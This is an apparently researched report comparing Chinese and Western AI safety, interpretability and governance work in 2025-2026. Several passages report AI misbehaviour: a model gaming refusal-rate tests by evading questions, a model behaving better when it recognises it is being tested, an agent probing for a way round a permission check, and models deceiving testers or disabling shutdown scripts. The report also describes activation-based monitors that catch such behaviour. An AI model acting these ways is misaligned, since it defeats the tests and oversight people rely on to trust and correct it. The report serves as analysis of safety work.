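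China's filing test, which limits how often a model can refuse acceptable political questions, could also miss this behaviour. If the assessor counts only outright refusals, a model could pass by replying to every question without answering most of them.

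## How do Chinese and Western priorities differ, and what explains it?

Western developers usually present interpretability as a way to make advanced AI safer, whereas Alibaba has presented Qwen-Scope mainly as a way to build better models at lower cost. The contrast has narrowed lately because the best-known Western teams have become more practical.

### What each side wants from interpretability

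Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, described a wider change of plan in December 2025. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on a task with a checkable result.

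Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Its researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that looked like tests with those on more ordinary prompts, then used the difference to suppress this recognition. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour had probably depended partly on knowing it was being tested. Concordia AI met the same problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro a year later, but couldn't run this experiment because it had no access to the model's activations.

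Anthropic changed its interpretability plans on 3 December 2026, the day DeepSeek published its risk policy. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved so difficult. The team was making better progress at translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. For example, a monitor of this kind might report that an agent tidying a customer's database is looking for a way around a permission check, even when the agent's visible messages look normal. Lindsey cautioned that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

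Alibaba's researchers also began with a fault, such as unwanted Chinese in an English answer, and judged the tool by whether it removed the fault. The two sides differ more in the faults they choose than in their method. Anthropic wants to know whether a model recognises a test or conceals a plan, while Alibaba left deception for later. No Chinese company has announced that it monitors its model's activations in a commercial service.

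Chinese universities, meanwhile, have kept pursuing the older goal of fully explaining a model's computations. Fudan's OpenMOSS group combined its tools into a complete replacement model two months after DeepMind's team announced that it was retreating from that goal.

### Who in China studies frontier risks?

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before its spring 2024 edition. Work was growing on topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". The 2026 edition counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

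The 2024 figure is an average and the later ones cover single months, so a conference deadline could have inflated April's count. But a nearly fourfold rise is too large for timing alone to explain.

The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two editions. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, so at most eight are at companies, state laboratories and other institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. Most of this research therefore happens outside the teams that train commercial models, and the growth in papers is weak evidence that companies have changed.

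SemiAnalysis, the US firm that counted safety results for 857 Chinese releases, also read 102 Chinese texts about AI. It found discussion of frontier risks in 86% of the texts by technical scientists and 23% of those by officials. In a sample this small, a few texts could move either figure by several points, but they couldn't close the 63-point gap. The figures only cover what people discuss, and a scientist who writes about loss of control may work on something else.

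The gap may also be less specific to China than it looks. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building first. Unlike scientists, officials in many countries are expected to deliver economic growth.

Chinese officials worry about AI, but often about different risks than their Western counterparts. In July 2026, a state-led project began building a safety benchmark aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In a September essay, the minister of state security named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow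 development*). CAICT accepted in a late 2025 report that highly advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this unlikely in the near term, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. Three months later, CAICT gave frontier risks much more weight in its own benchmark.

### Two views from one conference

The Asia Society's reports from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai include two accounts of safety that seem to conflict. In one, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance and already find the existing rules burdensome. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical and biological misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities.

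Paul Triolo attended the same conference and saw a maturing network of organisations that evaluate advanced models. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a single process, repeated throughout development, for testing a model's capabilities, safety, behaviour as an agent and use of tools. According to Triolo, Shanghai builds much of the technical infrastructure, while researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks to test for and how to fit them into international rules.

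Graylin's observations about safety mainly concern companies and regulators, and Triolo's mainly concern institutes, so both can be right. A country can have skilled evaluators while its companies release models those evaluators haven't examined, especially if the evaluators have no clear legal right to see models before release.

Events in the following months fit Triolo's optimism a little better, since DeepSeek and Tencent both sought outside tests that the published rules didn't require. But two companies are a small part of the industry, and DeepSeek's assessment came too late to affect the release.

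### Do the two sides differ in method, in purpose or only in disclosure?

Chinese researchers use SAEs, guard models, reinforcement learning and red-teaming much as Western researchers do. The main exception is monitors that read a model's activations in production. Borrowing goes both ways. American software libraries load Alibaba's dictionaries, and Fudan released its method for decomposing attention before Anthropic described its own.

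The difference is easiest to see in what labs disclose, but disclosure can't account for all of it. If Chinese labs did the same safety work as the leading American ones and only disclosed less of it, their models should do about as well in outside tests, and several don't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation that put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also suggested that it lags in safety.

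Western companies also vary widely, as Concordia AI's contrasting results for Grok and Claude showed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, said that compliance with companies' Seoul summit commitments was patchy worldwide, though none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Comparing China's whole industry with Anthropic alone would exaggerate the gap.

Chinese scientists and Western safety researchers largely share the same goals, judging by the 86% figure. The difference is greatest between companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ teams whose stated job is to use interpretability against dangerous behaviour, while Alibaba's published work has aimed mostly at quality. The two aims can overlap, as in DeepSeek's work against cheating agents.

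### How official language changed in 2026

Chinese leaders' speeches on AI used to mention safety near the end, often in a list with other governance topics, according to Xiaomeng Lu, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the July conference. In July, Xi gave the risks a prominent place and spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, another contributor, noted that Xi had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general, but that this was the first time he was known to apply it to AI.

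In his speech, Xi also distinguished two kinds of risk, which Arcesati and Lu translate as "inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生). Inherent risks come from the AI system itself, such as a flaw that makes an agent ignore instructions. Secondary risks come from the system's effects or use, such as a wave of fraud. Kristy Loke, writing in the Asia Society collection, sees an overlap with the Western distinction between misalignment and misuse. Arcesati is more cautious, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, seemed to extend the term to preserving human judgement and power. Xi may therefore be more worried about unpredictable machines than before without having adopted the safety community's view of why they would be dangerous.

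Triolo reports that one leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". On a visit to Washington in September, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, but did not agree to slow anything down.

The clearest warning came in November, when *Qiushi* published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", where AI improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The essay did not call for slower development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an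 authoritative outlet. It also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. But Lu points out that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models, and leaves open whether the new language is strategic or opportunistic. The Carnegie Endowment raised a similar doubt in 2025, suggesting that the government backed China's AI safety association mainly to take part in global discussions. A rule requiring capability tests would be much better evidence of a change than a speech.

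### What Chinese critics say about Western warnings

Several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed calls in September 2026 to slow development of the most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion in China is that American companies want to stop the race while they are ahead.

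The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Staff at Chinese labs told Graylin that a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing, and that the US government would let Chinese labs have more computing power if safety were a real American priority.

In a blog post that spread widely in September, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, imagined two extremes. In the first, which Liu called "communism" and presented as the hopeful one, AI makes everyone richer. In the second, a few companies own the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best models openly and cheaply, and so wants others to do it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translation of the post. Two months before Liu's post, Dean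 Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", Scientific American reported.

The critics have a point about motives, since a company that leads the market would probably gain from a rule that froze everyone's position. But a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. TC260, which has no American company to protect, also lists models deceiving their testers and disabling shutdown scripts as risks. Critics in the two countries also disagree about who would benefit from limits on AI. Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, while Chinese state media treated the same proposals as a way to hold China back.

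The argument about chips is weaker as a guide to policy, because a lab in a close race could use extra chips to train a larger model rather than to run safety tests. An agreement that reserved some computing power for safety tests would address the complaint better than a general lifting of controls, if anyone could verify it.

Many Western safety researchers share Liu's worry about concentrated power, and open weights do help with it. When Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack involving an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, its defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model had refused to help, according to Loke. But even when a model is free, few people own the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 flagship, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Open release also gives attackers the same tool, a problem that Liu's passage on fair access doesn't solve.

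Some sceptics in China doubt the danger of AI more than the motives behind the warnings. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes warnings of doom as remote and distinctly Western to many people there. If an AI went rogue, the article suggests, Beijing might shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. A government with that much power over networks probably could stop many incidents at home, but it couldn't shut down copies of an open-weight model on servers in other countries. The plan would also work only if somebody noticed the problem in time, which is why an agent that hides what it is doing is dangerous.

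### Five explanations

Content rules are the best explanation for what Chinese labs test, while what they leave out is best explained by beliefs about advanced AI. Scarce computing power, commercial pressure and open-weight release also explain some of the difference, though less than people who favor these explanations often suppose.

#### Compliance with content rules

A public chatbot in China can't launch without passing content tests, but no published rule requires a test of dangerous capabilities, so managers with a small safety team have a clear reason to assign it to content testing. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) also cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI. The strength of Qwen3Guard in political content, for example, is consistent with these requirements.

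But the rules only set a minimum. DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory work under the same government as other Chinese labs and have still published on dangerous capabilities. No regulator required Alibaba to study repetition, either. Content rules can explain why labs do a certain kind of testing first, but not why most labs don't go on to do other kinds.

Outsiders also disagree about how much the rules reveal about Chinese concerns. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as the West, and Sheehan has argued that the official idea of AI safety has started to include concerns about existential risk. China Media Project urges caution about such readings because of the political sense of *anquan*. In 2026, both sides can find support in TC260's chatbot standard and its Governance Framework.

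#### Scarce computing power

Chinese labs are short of computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading ones, and engineers lose time adapting models to the Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total computing power at the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, but cautions that a single total is an incomplete measure. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

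Much safety work needs very little computing power, however. A rough calculation for Qwen3-8B shows the scale. By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. Alibaba trained the model on about 36 trillion tokens:

pre-training = 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

One Qwen-Scope set for this model has about 19 billion parameters across its 36 layers, and Alibaba trained it on 0.5 billion tokens:

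SAE training = (2 × 8 billion + 6 × 19 billion) × 0.5 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

The whole set of SAEs therefore took less than 0.01% as much computing to train as the model. Failed attempts would add to the total, but even a hundred of them would leave it below 1%.

Testing agents takes more compute, because each attempt may run for hours and testers need many attempts. A shortage of chips could plausibly limit this work. It can't explain missing refusal rates or jailbreak results, which a university group can produce, and it doesn't affect whether a company publishes results it already has. The shortage of engineers' time may matter more than the shortage of chips.

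#### Commercial pressure

Chinese labs earn little at home from text and general-purpose assistants. Graylin found that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for video generation, but that growth in other services comes mostly from abroad. This gives the labs good reasons to release quickly and to fix faults that customers notice, such as an English answer that switches into Chinese. Customers would not notice if a model became slightly better at hiding its plans.

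Money also affects who can do safety research outside the companies. Nick Corvino, a writer for ChinaTalk, argues that China has little philanthropic funding for the field and few established full-time jobs for independent researchers. Foreign charities must register an office or work through a Chinese partner. According to EconoTimes' summary of the argument, commercial safety firms depend on customers willing to pay. There are no figures for how much independent groups receive, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

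American labs face commercial pressure too, which weakens this explanation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely and still publish tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek also fits the explanation poorly. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it should have had more freedom than its rivals to publish safety results, but the launch report for its R1 model contained almost none.

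Commercial pressure could even start to push Chinese labs toward safety work, because foreign customers, especially large companies and governments, may ask for safety results before they buy. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

#### Open-weight release

Anthropic can monitor Claude's activations because it runs Claude on computers it controls. A company that releases its weights can't monitor the activations of copies that others run, so it has less to gain from building such monitors. Open release may help explain why Chinese interpretability work has leaned towards training and debugging, whose benefits remain in the released weights.

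The same fact ought to make developers test more carefully before a release, but few Chinese models have launched with published test results. Google released Gemma Scope 2 for a family of open-weight models, which shows that open weights and safety-minded interpretability can go together. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also run their own large services, where a monitor would work as well as it does for Claude.

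The government has so far tolerated the risk. Webster infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them unacceptably dangerous. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that Xi urged people at the July conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech. Lab leaders said they felt no official pressure to close their models, even as newspapers reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best ones.

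A stronger model might test that tolerance. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what would happen if a Chinese lab built something similar. The lab might release it with little interference. The government might give it first to ministries, then to trusted companies, and only later to a limited group of consumers. Or the model might stay inside labs and ministries and outsiders would hear only rumours, so disclosure would get worse when testing was most important.

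#### Different beliefs about advanced AI

Graylin found that Chinese labs tend to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI smart enough to do human work, and to treat it as one long-term goal among several. On that view, an advanced model is a very capable tool, and the natural safety questions are whether it works and who might abuse it. People who expect a superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human, have more reason to spend money now on finding out whether a model is hiding something. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

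If Lu's account of the official change is right, a good part of the difference between the two countries has a simpler cause, which is that Chinese models approached the frontier later. While the models lagged, decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought rules for applications were enough. They became more interested as the models caught up.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese and Western beliefs about AI aren't deeply different. China's technical scientists discuss frontier risks in most of their texts. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". These views suggest that they expect AI to become more than an ordinary tool. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) draws on interviews with a dozen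 specialists, held after several AI experts had insisted for years that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced that artificial general intelligence is coming.

People don't always act on their beliefs. Liu expects AI to write chip code as well as any specialist within a year and mourns the loss, but still helps build it because other companies would do so anyway. Thompson often hears the same reasoning in the United States, where people who want to slow down conclude they can't unless China does. Each side can believe in the danger and still treat the other's progress as a reason to continue. A lab in that position may well want better safety tools, but it will be most willing to pay for those that don't delay a release.
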